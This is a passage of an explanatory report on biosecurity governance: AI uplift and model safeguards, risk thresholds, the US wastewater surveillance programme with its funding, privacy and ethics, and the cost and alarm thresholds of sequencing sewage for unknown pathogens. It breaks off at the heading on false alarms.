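# Governing biosecurity in the age of AI: pathogen surveillance, limits on AI models, and who sets the risk thresholds

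## The measures, the institutions and the meaning of a risk threshold

Biosecurity is the effort to stop people from deliberately making, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents. The related field of biosafety deals with accidents in legitimate research. Biosecurity now also covers artificial intelligence, because some AI systems can explain laboratory methods and others can design biological molecules.

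Governments and companies rely on two kinds of measures, pathogen surveillance and safeguards. Pathogen surveillance is routine testing of people, animals or the environment to find out which disease agents are spreading. Wastewater surveillance does this by testing sewage, which contains traces from everyone on the same sewer. Safeguards work earlier, by keeping an AI system from giving dangerous help. A developer can filter the system's answers, check who the user is, or train the system to refuse dangerous requests. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can likewise check orders and customers before making it. All of these measures require someone to decide how much risk is too much.

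The worst case considered here is a pandemic. RAND (2026), a US research organisation, wrote its biosecurity strategy for events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, cites the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, as a naturally occurring precedent.

### Chatbots, biological AI models and the laboratory

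General chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. In biology, they find and combine published information, help to plan experiments and suggest why one failed. Biological AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose, and they typically make predictions about mutations or generate entirely new sequences. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports the view of experts at a 2025 roundtable that chatbots lower the barrier to entry for many people, while biological models used for design may extend what already skilled people can do.

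This difference determines which safeguards can work. A chatbot can refuse a request because it is written in words, which reveal something about its purpose, but a protein or DNA model receives mostly sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that such a model has no notion of intent and cannot decline, so control has to come from outside it, through rules on who may use the model, choices about its training data, and checks on its output.

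Studies measure uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the other tools available to them, either on computer-based tasks or in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues review the main studies. An OpenAI study with 100 participants found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain over internet access, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI, but both tested models that are now old. In a 2026 study covering eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, the best model scored 43.8%, against 22.1% for virologists answering within their own expertise. Yet a randomised laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found that AI did not significantly increase novices'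 completion of physical tasks.

Much laboratory skill is tacit, because people acquire it through practice and cannot fully write it down. An attacker also needs equipment and materials, and living material varies enough that a correct protocol can still fail. Analysts disagree about how long these obstacles will hold. Harvard's Belfer Center judges in *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* that they still matter but are weakening, and one analysis in Chan and colleagues' review holds that others have overstated the importance of tacit skill. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), says language models already provide meaningful technical guidance across the whole process of engineering a pathogen. The laboratory trial is best read as evidence about novices using last year's models. It has little bearing on trained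 biologists, who can ask sharper questions and recognise a bad answer, or on insiders who already have a laboratory.

The evidence on biological AI models is different because the question is what they can design. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues found no published study that took a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental validation. They also caution against equating novelty with danger, because a high-consequence agent would need several other traits at once.

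The two kinds of system are already becoming harder to tell apart. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude, a general model, had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, a step in drug development. Anthropic withholds such capabilities from general access in its most capable model. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and use other software, can also run biological models for a user. A safeguard that works for one model alone may therefore fail to cover what models can do in combination.

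### Where society can intervene

People can intervene at several points between a harmful intention and an epidemic. The earliest is the data. Holders of sensitive pathogen data can restrict access to it, and developers can leave it out of training. The next is the model, where developers can use refusals, filters and managed access, which limits use to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. Chan and colleagues regard access as the most consequential choice at this stage. Once a developer releases open weights, the files that let anyone run and alter the model, it can no longer monitor use, withdraw access or screen output.

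DNA orders matter because a digital design can't harm anyone until someone makes it. When an order is placed, the supplier can see both the sequence and the customer, and voluntary US guidance issued in 2010 asked suppliers to examine both. Edward You, who represented the FBI in that work, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the participants developed lists and screens for what people were ordering but did much less about intent. The United States issued a new policy on synthesis screening in November 2026. In the laboratory, institutions can require human approval before automated equipment runs a sensitive procedure, and the Belfer Center wants a federal licence for buyers of some equipment.

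Detection and response come last. They include surveillance, which does not prevent the first infection. The Belfer Center complains that health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. Better surveillance is meant to give officials extra days or weeks to warn the public, isolate cases and start on vaccines. RAND also counts preparedness as deterrence, presumably because an attacker who expects a quick response has less to gain. AI has uses at this stage too, and the Bipartisan Commission's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled surveillance and diagnostics.

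The main argument for funding both surveillance and safeguards is that they fail in different ways. A safeguard's designers have to anticipate a form of misuse, and the safeguard does nothing about a natural outbreak. Surveillance can catch an outbreak from any source if the system tests for the agent or can recognise an unfamiliar one. Guerra argues for RAND's nine layers of defence on the same grounds, because an attacker might get round any one of them but each makes an attack harder.

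### Three kinds of threshold

A risk threshold is the level of expected harm above which someone judges an activity unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines that level in terms of likelihood and severity. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Under the approach common in such industries, an operator whose risk falls between the two levels must keep reducing it until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

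AI mostly adds to dangers that already exist, so a threshold for AI usually has to apply to the increase in risk. Koessler and colleagues want that increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A capability threshold describes what an AI model can do. When a model meets the description, its developer applies stronger safeguards. Companies word these descriptions quite differently. An alarm threshold is the amount of evidence a surveillance system requires before it reports a possible outbreak. Setting it high delays the report, while setting it low causes more false alarms, which do lasting damage. BioWatch, a US programme meant to detect biological attacks on cities, often reacted to naturally occurring microbes, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that these errors undermined trust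 in it.

Bathing water standards show how a risk threshold can be turned into measurable limits. The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *2012 Recreational Water Quality Criteria* (2012) recommends limits for beaches, lakes and rivers. One of its two options starts from an estimated 36 illnesses per 1,000 swimmers. Because future illnesses cannot be counted, the agency translates that rate into levels of bacteria that indicate faecal contamination. The average over 30 days should not exceed 35 enterococci per 100 millilitres or, if a state tests fresh water for *E. coli* instead, 126 per 100 millilitres. Both limits represent the same risk, although the second is more than three times the first. No more than a tenth of samples should exceed 130 for enterococci or 410 for *E. coli*. Surfrider's *EPA releases new water quality criteria* gives a separate precautionary value for warning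 bathers, which is 70 enterococci at this level of risk.

Here the illness rate is the risk threshold. Like a capability threshold for AI, the 30-day average is a measurable stand-in that triggers action. The warning value is an alarm threshold.

Koessler and colleagues recommend the same order for AI, which is to decide how much risk is acceptable, model the routes from a capability to harm, and then find the capability at which the risk would pass the limit. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers of the most advanced systems usually use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, often with little attention to outside factors such as who might want to cause harm. This is like a beach authority setting a bacteria limit without deciding how many sick swimmers it would accept.

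### Choosing a limit and judging whether a system has crossed it

EPA's other option starts from 32 illnesses per 1,000 swimmers and leads to stricter averages of 30 enterococci or 100 *E. coli*. The agency considers either option protective and lets the states choose. A laboratory can count the bacteria in a sample, and epidemiologists can estimate how many people will fall ill at that count. But people with the same data can reasonably disagree about whether sparing four more swimmers in a thousand justifies closing the beach on more days, because the answer also depends on what they value.

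Institutions set very different risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British body treated a yearly likelihood of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, and a Swiss office set its limit for fixed installations and tunnels at 1 in a billion. Some of that 100,000-fold gap may reflect the different activities, but measurement is unlikely to account for all of it. Whoever sets a limit has to weigh harm against benefit, decide how much spending to require for a given reduction in risk, and balance the danger of missing a real threat against the harm of acting on a false one. Who bears the risk matters too. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that two risks of equal size need not be equally acceptable, because endangering oneself to make a fortune is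 different from endangering someone else.

Whether a given model or outbreak has crossed the limit is a technical question, but it is hard to answer for AI. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant information is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Tests also lag behind the models. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and concerned models from 2022.

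The two questions overlap somewhat. An analyst who estimates a risk must still decide how much doubt to tolerate and what to compare the model with, and a company that wants to release a product has reason to prefer a low estimate. The science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff argues that even technical policy-making should attend more openly to its political foundations. Separating the questions still helps to settle who should answer each. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, and Ziosi and colleagues note proposals for public input through panels. At present, companies make much of the choice of threshold implicitly each time they release a model.

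### Who holds which power

| Body | What it can decide | Main limit on its power |
|---|---|---|
| Health agencies | What to test for, where, and when to warn the public | Depend on yearly budgets and local cooperation; little say over AI models |
| Standards bodies, such as ISO or the US institute NIST | Methods for measuring and managing risk | Standards stay voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them |
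| AI institutes, such as CAISI in the US and the AI Security Institute in the UK | How to test models for dangerous capabilities | Usually cannot block a release |
| Developers | Capability thresholds, safeguards, access, release of weights | Have a commercial stake in the answer |
| Legislatures | Binding duties, penalties and funding | Slow; authority largely ends at the border |
| Treaty bodies, such as the meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention | Common prohibitions and rules between states | Need states' consent; weak enforcement |

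None of the bodies in the table controls every step. The health agency that would manage an epidemic has no vote on the release of a model, and the developer that sets a capability threshold would bear only a small part of the harm if it set the threshold too high. Participants at the roundtable said this fragmentation was one reason work on biological risk has moved slowly.

### Why the measures provoke dispute

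Biosecurity measures impose immediate burdens, but their benefits are invisible. A city pays for sewage tests every year, and a scientist notices at once when a chatbot refuses a legitimate question. A minister can't show a finance committee an epidemic that never happened, so supporters have to argue from probabilities, while opponents can nearly always point to an expense.

Privacy is a second source of resistance. Sewage mixes the traces of many people, which protects individuals, but metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can pick up human DNA along with the microbes. Checks on AI users and DNA customers also create records of what people study. The Belfer Center cites a 2023 breach that exposed genetic and ancestry data from millions of users of 23andMe, a consumer genetics company.

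Many biologists object on grounds of openness. They publish data and software so that others can check and extend their work. Guerra told Axios that this openness is a good thing, meant to aid discovery and save lives. She proposes tiers of access that would restrict only the most easily misused datasets to legitimate scientists. Even that would slow some research, and someone would have to decide who counts as legitimate.

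COVID-19 made biosecurity harder to govern. Disputes over school closures, vaccine mandates and the origin of the virus led part of the public to lose confidence in health agencies, especially in the United States. Those agencies are now asking for money and permission to watch for the next outbreak.

Commercial rivalry mainly affects the governance of AI. The Belfer Center describes company safeguards as mostly voluntary and vulnerable to competitive pressure, but warns that heavy regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Koessler and colleagues point out that if each company counts its competitors' expected models as part of the existing risk, its own contribution looks small, and every company can justify behaving recklessly on the ground that the others will.

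## Testing sewage for known diseases: the US wastewater programme

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched the National Wastewater Surveillance System in September 2020 to track the virus that causes COVID-19. The CDC now also publishes wastewater data on influenza A, measles, mpox, avian influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants. Infected people shed viral material into the sewer whether or not they feel ill or see a doctor, so sewage can reveal a rise in infections before clinics notice it.

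### From the sewer to the laboratory

A health department begins by choosing which treatment plants to sample. CDC's *Developing a Wastewater Surveillance Sampling Strategy*, guidance from the COVID-19 period, suggests plants that cover a set share of the population, serve people at high risk, or serve places where few people get tested. It also tells health departments to ask the plant's engineers how much of the flow comes from homes and how much from industry.

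At the plant, workers or an automatic sampler collect small amounts of untreated sewage, typically over 24 hours, and pool them into a composite sample of about a litre. A single scoop would reflect only the sewage flowing past at that moment. Some plants instead supply sludge, the solids that settle out early in treatment, because the virus is more concentrated there. But most operators find liquid easier to collect, and it made up more than 70% of the samples analysed in *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026).

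The laboratory adds a known quantity of a different virus to the sample, most often one that infects cattle. Staff then concentrate the sample, extract the genetic material and measure it. If they recover only half of the added virus, they can assume they also lost about half of the target and correct for the loss.

Laboratories measure the target with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies one chosen stretch of genetic code until there is enough to detect. Most now use digital PCR, in which they divide the sample into many tiny portions, often droplets, and count those where copying takes place. CDC's *Wastewater Surveillance Data Reporting and Analytics* treats the COVID-19 virus as present if at least three droplets are positive.

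PCR detects only the pathogens a laboratory chooses to test for. Metagenomic sequencing is the proposed way to detect others. Once officials know which pathogen to look for, the system can adapt quickly. After avian influenza broke out in dairy cattle in 2024, the number of sites testing for the H5 subtype rose from 25 to 551 within a year.

The programme is slow to report results. In 2023 and 2024 the median result reached CDC's database seven days after sampling. Laboratories usually finished testing within two or three days, and the upload came about four days later. Most health departments were still submitting their data manually. CDC then checks the figures on Thursday and publishes them on Friday. If sewage gives only a few days' warning, the delay between testing and publication can use up most of that time.

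### Turning a measurement into a warning

A storm that doubles the flow into a treatment plant will halve the concentration of virus, even if the number of infected people has not changed. Analysts can correct for this by multiplying the concentration by the day's flow, because the doubled flow cancels out the halved concentration. They can then divide by the number of people on the sewer to get viral gene copies per person per day, which lets them compare one town with another.

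CDC dropped this adjustment from its main public measure in August 2025. The agency explained that changes in the measure should reflect the virus and not the flow data, that a simpler calculation leaves less room for error, and that the measure already compares each site with its own past. That comparison removes lasting differences between plants but does not correct for dilution during a storm, although averaging the week's samples should reduce the effect. Georgia's wastewater programme still adjusts for flow and population in its own reports (GA NWSS, 2026).

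CDC's *Using the Wastewater Viral Activity Level* sets out the current calculation. Analysts take the logarithm of each concentration to limit the influence of a few very high readings. They use the 10th percentile of two years of readings at a site as its typical low level. They subtract this from the current reading and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the readings usually vary. The score shows how far the virus has risen above its usual low at that site. It does not show how many people are infected, and CDC warned against estimating that number in its COVID-19 guidance because there were too few data on how much virus people shed.

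CDC sorts the scores into five categories, from very low to very high. The boundaries between categories work as alarm thresholds, since CDC uses a "high" label to warn residents that their risk of infection may have risen. CDC changed these boundaries in August 2026. Its *State/Territory Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* records the earlier values.

| Virus | "High" began above | "High" now begins above | "Very high" began above | "Very high" now begins above |
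|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza A | 11.2 | 10.2 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| COVID-19 | 5.3 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 11.6 |
| RSV | 8.0 | 5.4 | 11.0 | 8.1 |

A COVID-19 score of 7.9 was "very high" before the change and is now "moderate". CDC describes the updates as minor. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections in the US*, an opinion article from December 2026, accuses the agency of using reassuring colours on its map without advance notice. It calculates that at least 37 states would have been in higher categories in late November under the 2024 boundaries.

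The boundaries for influenza and RSV fell at the same time, which is evidence against a general wish to play down disease. A change of method may explain much of the rise for COVID-19. CDC used to set that virus's boundaries by percentiles, and now sets them by natural breaks in the last two years of data, as it already did for the other two. Still, "minor" is a poor word for an increase of almost half, and people used to the old map deserved a warning.

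CDC bases both sets of boundaries on the spread of recent readings, then checks the categories against data on patients' visits. It does not start from an amount of illness that someone has judged acceptable, as EPA does for its bathing water limits. If COVID-19 settled at a permanently higher level, the baseline and the boundaries would gradually rise with it, and the map could return to showing lower categories.

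For avian influenza, by contrast, CDC reports only whether a site detected the H5 subtype that week. Even a single detection appears on the map.

### Coverage and cost

Mark-Carew and colleagues count 1,871 sites that reported in 2024, down from 1,967 in 2023, and put coverage at about 45% of the population. They also give a figure of 54%, which apparently includes every site that has reported at any time since 2020. In August 2026, CDC was receiving data from more than 1,000 sites each week.

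Coverage favours cities. Metropolitan counties make up 39% of all US counties but about 60% of those in the network, and roughly a fifth of Americans live in places without sewers. Coverage also differs by income. *Improving utility and value of wastewater-based epidemiology data for community stakeholders* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the number of participating counties rose from 584 in 2023 to 751 in 2025, while the number with a median household income between $40,000 and $50,000 fell by 25. People in poor and rural areas often have less access to clinical testing as well, so wastewater testing could add the most in the areas it covers least.

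CDC has awarded health departments more than $500 million for wastewater surveillance. Supporters want at least $120 million for 2027, which is about 80 cents for each of the 150 million people CDC says the system covers. CDC estimates, in a notice summarised by PolicyRisk (2026), that health departments, laboratories and utilities spend about 453,505 hours a year on the system, equivalent to more than 200 full-time jobs.

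### Who can refuse

The utility, which often belongs to a city, controls access to the sewage. CDC's recommendations on sampling and testing are voluntary, and if a utility declines to take part, the data do not cover its community. Representative Robert Garcia introduced a bill in January 2025 to expand the system, but it would still let utilities refuse, according to Congress.wiki (2025). The bill would authorise $150 million a year, and Congress has not passed it.

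State and local health departments manage about 80% of the sites. They help decide which treatment plants are suitable, arrange the testing and send the results to CDC. If a state can't pay for a test, the testing stops. Virginia tested sewage for mpox until the funding ended in September 2023, according to Axios' *Your poop is tracking public health threats in Virginia* (2024).

CDC also receives data that does not pass through state laboratories. It pays a contractor, the health technology company Verily, to test samples from some sites. It also receives data from WastewaterSCAN, a philanthropically funded partnership between Stanford University, Emory University and Verily, which supplied 18% of the samples in 2024. These routes can provide data where a health department lacks the staff or interest to do so, but they make national monitoring depend on a company's contract and continued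 philanthropic funding.

CDC controls the grants, the data format and the national map. It can't order a city to sample its sewage, and it needs the local jurisdiction's approval to display certain results, including any from a tribal community or from a sewer that serves fewer than 3,000 people. If CDC withdrew, states could still publish their own data, as some already do, but nobody would fund the common measure that makes those data comparable.

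### Federal money from 2025 to 2027

The programme grew using temporary emergency funds that Congress approved during the pandemic. The National Environmental Health Association (NEHA) describes the programme as supported solely by this supplemental money.

The Trump administration proposed cutting the programme from $125 million to $25 million for the fiscal year that began in October 2025. Those figures come from a petition, Resistbot's *Fully Fund CDC Wastewater Surveillance Program*, so they deserve some caution. Congress finished that year's budget four months late, and the act Trump signed on 3 February 2026 kept CDC's total at about $9.1 billion and rejected many of the deepest cuts, according to an analysis by the non-profit Trust for America's Health that appears in Homeland Security News Wire's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*.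 An equipment vendor's article, Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026), concluded that the programme was no longer in crisis.

Concern about funding returned in April, when the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) joined other organisations in asking for the $120 million and warned that the country could lose the system after 30 September. NEHA added that CDC had used up its supplemental funds and would have no money to run the national programme after that date. The February act may have secured the programme only until the end of the fiscal year, or supporters may have read it too optimistically. The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026) reported that by June state health departments were preparing for gaps in their grants.

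The administration's 2027 budget request would reduce CDC's core budget to $5.485 billion. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the request would also move several CDC programmes to other agencies, so part of the reduction is a transfer.

The system survived the September deadline. CDC awarded Verily a new testing contract two days before it, and in November it still listed grants to health departments as a source of support. But CDC's *National Wastewater Data for Respiratory Viruses* (2026) announced a gap in the data from about 200 sites while sampling and testing restarted, as the respiratory season began. Besides money, CDC needs people to manage grants and check data, and it had about 28% fewer staff in May 2026 than at the end of September 2024.

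### Consent, privacy and the number of people on the pipe

Nobody asks residents for permission to test their sewage. Chillag and Fenton (2025) defend this practice in *Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in Infectious Diseases Public Health Wastewater Surveillance*, written for the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials. They argue that public health surveillance is generally low in risk and that its value comes from covering whole populations, so asking each person would be impractical and would deprive the community of the benefit. In return, health departments take on a greater duty to protect the data and to use them to benefit the people they came from.

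That defence is strong for a city, where a treatment plant may serve 200,000 people and a positive sample identifies no one. It is weaker for a dormitory. If a building houses 150 students and one of them has stayed in bed that week, a positive sample nearly identifies the patient. Results from small sites also vary more, because the sewage comes from fewer people and has had less time to mix. According to CDC guidance, testing a small group's sewage can also cost more than monitoring cases directly.

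CDC protects privacy mainly by limiting what it publishes. It won't publish results from single facilities, or from sewers serving fewer than 3,000 people, unless the local jurisdiction approves. A university or city can still test one building and act on the result. During the pandemic, researchers looking for the origin of rare coronavirus lineages tested individual buildings, sometimes hoping to identify the infected person by combining sewage results with other data. Chillag and Fenton accept small-scale testing only where a clear public health purpose justifies it. Rural communities may have such a purpose, since a strict minimum size would exclude many of them.

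A PCR test for influenza does not detect the human DNA in sewage, but sequencing can pick up fragments of it. CDC removes these with software before it uses the data. It considers the chance of identifying anyone small and theoretical, because someone would need a matching DNA profile and the agency has none, but police forces and genealogy companies do hold such profiles. Removing human sequences from the data also leaves human DNA in any samples that laboratories have frozen. Chillag and Fenton therefore want clear rules on who owns stored samples, how long they are kept and who may use them.

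### Police and drug testing

Researchers first used sewage testing to estimate drug consumption, starting with a trial project in 2005. CDC's programme covers only infectious diseases, but a state can add drugs for health reasons. Virginia's health department wanted to track fentanyl because of overdose deaths, and the state's proposed budget set aside $400,000 for a one-year pilot in three places.

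Police use of wastewater data is more contentious. Chillag and Fenton count it among the uses unrelated to public health that can destroy trust in the testing. They write that a health department should stop the programme, or never begin it, if the pressure for such uses becomes severe enough. The police would learn little from city-wide samples, because a total for the whole population does not identify a suspect, but they would learn more by sampling from a manhole on one street.

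By contrast, *Improving utility and value* proposes testing the same sample for viruses, drugs, alcohol, stress hormones and traces of antidepressants, so that more professions find the data worth paying for. This would probably help with the budget, but it would also make each sample far more revealing and give more agencies a reason to ask for the data.

The legal position is unsettled, and Chillag and Fenton leave it outside their framework. The closest US Supreme Court ruling may be *California v. Greenwood* (1988), which allowed police to search rubbish left at the kerb without a warrant. A court might treat sewage differently, because a household can choose what it puts in the bin but can hardly stop using the drains. Until a court decides, how the data can be used depends largely on agreements among utilities, laboratories and health departments, which can specify who owns the data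 and forbid other uses.

### Stigma and avian influenza

A result can harm a group without identifying anyone in it. Chillag and Fenton describe a hypothetical health department that finds rising levels of a vaccine-preventable disease in sewage from a neighbourhood where many immigrants have recently settled. Hostility towards them is already circulating on social media. Publishing the finding could increase that hostility, but withholding it could leave the neighbourhood's children without the vaccination campaign they need. The department could sample a larger area to avoid singling out the neighbourhood, but that would also hide the need for vaccines. The framework sets no answer but urges officials to involve community leaders before they choose a new disease to test for or release the results.

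Avian influenza raises a similar problem for farmers. CDC reports H5 detections site by site, but summarises COVID-19 and ordinary influenza by state. Sewers can carry industrial as well as household waste, and in a dairy region that may include milk. A detection in a town's sewage might therefore come from infected people, animal products or some other source. Reporting it could lead to inspections and lost sales for dairy farmers before anyone has found a sick cow nearby.

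Health officials can reply that the result refers to a sewer, not a farm, and that CDC shows only approximate locations for treatment plants, but this is unlikely to reassure the farmers in a county with two dairies. Yet withholding the result would leave farm workers, who face the greatest exposure, without a warning. Officials also need farmers' help, because only tests on animals and workers can establish where the virus came from. In 2024 CDC worked with other sectors under an approach called One Health, which treats human and animal disease as a shared problem. This gives farming agencies a say in how officials interpret a detection, but may delay the release of results.

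### What the ethics frameworks ask, and whether the public agrees

Chillag and Fenton organise their advice around trust, reciprocity, fairness, the common good and privacy. For each programme they ask who benefits, who could be harmed, whether the scale is necessary and whether the affected communities have had a chance to object. They recommend that CDC give ethics staff real influence over decisions, support independent advisory bodies and include ethics work in its grants. They also say Native American and Alaska Native tribes should own the data from their communities. The National Academies' *Wastewater-based Disease Surveillance for Public Health Action* (2023) recommends that CDC choose target diseases through an open process with published criteria.

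The framework is not binding, and CDC can revise its own display rules. Laboratories that test sewage do not face the oversight and proficiency tests that apply to clinical laboratories. The most practical way to enforce an ethical standard would be to make it a condition of federal grants, but this would work only while the grants continue.

Public opinion broadly matches the distinction between testing a city and testing a dormitory. National surveys cited by Chillag and Fenton found strong support for testing on a scale that preserves anonymity, and less for testing smaller, specific places. Respondents would give up some privacy for the community's health if they trusted officials to protect the data. Health agencies can't assume they have that trust after the disputes over COVID-19.

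### Why programmes close or go unused

The review *Improving utility and value* finds that many well-designed programmes closed or went unused because the people producing the data and the people meant to act on them were poorly connected. It does not treat public opposition as the main cause. It cites a 2024 survey by the Association of Public Health Laboratories in which uncertainty about how to use the data was the largest barrier to running a programme. Other research it cites found that officials recognised the value of sewage data but often left them out of their decisions during the pandemic.

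Some of that hesitation is reasonable. CDC's COVID-19 guidance told officials never to base an intervention on sewage data alone or treat a negative result as proof that a community was free of infection. A health officer who sees a sudden rise therefore has to seek confirmation, perhaps by offering more clinical tests, before recommending expensive measures. Cheaper steps can begin sooner. For example, CDC says early detection of enterovirus D68, a respiratory virus, lets hospitals prepare for a possible surge in patients.

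## Sequencing sewage for unknown pathogens: when to raise an alarm

Hospitals can prepare for enterovirus D68 because laboratories already have a test for it. Scientists can't design a PCR test for a pathogen until they know part of its genetic sequence. If a new virus lacks the sequences that existing tests detect, a laboratory could test a city's sewage for ten diseases every week and find nothing unusual while the virus spread. An engineered pathogen, including one designed with AI, could go unnoticed for the same reason.

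Simon Grimm's policy brief *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* describes how metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem. Laboratory staff break up all the DNA and RNA in a sample, a machine reads the fragments, and software compares each "read" with databases of known organisms. A new virus with known relatives would appear as a partial match. Its reads might resemble influenza but differ by 15% from every strain on record. Genetic engineering is harder to recognise. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for engineered threats in sewage as a very small effort that depends mostly on private money.

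A third method, hybrid capture, uses molecular probes to pull out the genetic material of a set list of known viruses before sequencing. It covers far more pathogens than PCR but may miss a virus unlike any on the list. Adalja and colleagues would use PCR for a few priority diseases, hybrid capture for broad panels, and full metagenomic sequencing to find unknown pathogens.

SecureBio Detection, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, develops metagenomic sequencing as an early warning system. It is part of SecureBio, the US non-profit where Grimm works. Adalja and colleagues also credit CASPER, a coalition of academic, government and private laboratories, with detecting a single case of measles in sewage from Cook County, Illinois. That is impressive, but one success with a known virus is weak evidence of how reliably the method would find a rare new one.

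### How common a virus must be before sequencing finds it

Only about one read in 10,000 in CASPER's data comes from a human virus (McLaren, 2026, *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses*). Most of the rest come from bacteria, many of which live in the sewer. To detect a rare virus, a laboratory has to sequence a very large number of fragments, which is expensive.

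In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated how expensive it would be to detect viruses early by sequencing sewage. The Lancet Microbe published the study after a March 2025 revision. The team reanalysed 481 sewage samples from four earlier studies, with about seven billion reads in total. Three of the studies sequenced RNA, the genetic material of influenza and coronaviruses, in sewage from California and Ohio between 2020 and 2022. The fourth sequenced DNA in sewage from Copenhagen. The researchers then gathered estimates of how common 11 viruses had been in each place at the time.

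Their model relies on relative abundance, the share of all reads that come from a given virus. When infections are rare, this share rises in proportion to them. For each virus and study, the team estimated the conversion factor between infections and relative abundance, and its uncertainty. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes the main result as the share of reads expected when 1% of people have the virus or, for short infections, catch it in a given week.

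For the COVID-19 virus at that level, the studies' results ranged from one read in about 4 million to one in 2.6 billion. Norovirus, which spreads through faeces, was much more abundant. For HIV and Epstein–Barr virus, the studies differed by only about a factor of ten, although some of the apparent HIV may have been laboratory material that contains parts of the virus. Influenza did not appear in any of the samples sequenced without enrichment. Little influenza was circulating during the pandemic, so this does not prove that the method would miss it, but the gap is worrying in a system meant to warn of the next pandemic.

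Results differ widely between studies of the same virus, which suggests that sewers and laboratory methods have a large effect. Stormwater and farm waste dilute human waste, and viruses decay when they spend a long time in warm pipes.

The researchers then estimated the yearly cost of laboratory processing and sequencing at one site to detect a virus by the time 1% or 0.01% of the population had caught it. They counted a virus as detected after 100 reads. In a city of one million people, those percentages equal 10,000 and 100 infections.

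| Virus and method | Yearly cost to detect by 1% infected | Yearly cost to detect by 0.01% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, metagenomic sequencing | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.91 million |
| COVID-19 virus, metagenomic sequencing | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $1.98 million to over $1 billion |
| COVID-19 virus, hybrid capture | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

The highest cost estimates for metagenomic sequencing come from the Ohio data. The manuscript's discussion gives a top cost of $2 million for norovirus, which is inconsistent with the Ohio figure. But even the lowest estimate for detecting a COVID-like virus at 100 infections is almost $2 million a year for one city.

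Hybrid capture makes it much cheaper to detect viruses on the probe list. The relative abundance of a norovirus type that was not on the list fell fivefold in one study and rose 25-fold in the other. Grimm and colleagues support trying hybrid capture for known viruses but warn that it may reduce sensitivity to unexpected ones.

### What a higher threshold costs in time

Grimm and colleagues considered alarm thresholds from 10 to 1,000 reads. The number a laboratory can expect to see follows from a simple formula:

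expected pathogen reads = total reads × relative abundance

Suppose a laboratory reads a billion fragments a week from the sewage of a city of one million, and a new virus makes up one read in ten million when 1% of residents catch it in a week. These numbers are illustrative, although the virus's share of reads falls within the range for the COVID-19 virus. The laboratory can expect 100 reads of the virus in a week with 10,000 new infections, and 10 in a week with 1,000.

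A threshold of 10 reads would therefore trigger an alarm at about 1,000 new infections a week, and a threshold of 100 at about 10,000. A tenfold rise takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings, so if infections double every five days, the higher threshold would delay the alarm by about 17 days. Raising the threshold from 10 to 1,000 would delay it by at least 33 days, and probably longer, because the epidemic would start to slow as fewer people remained to infect.

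The laboratory could avoid the delay by reading ten times as many fragments, but it would have to pay for them every week, including during the many years when no new virus appeared. Chance also matters when the numbers are small. Even under ideal conditions, a laboratory that expects three reads from a virus will find none about one time in twenty.

### What a lower threshold costs in false alarms

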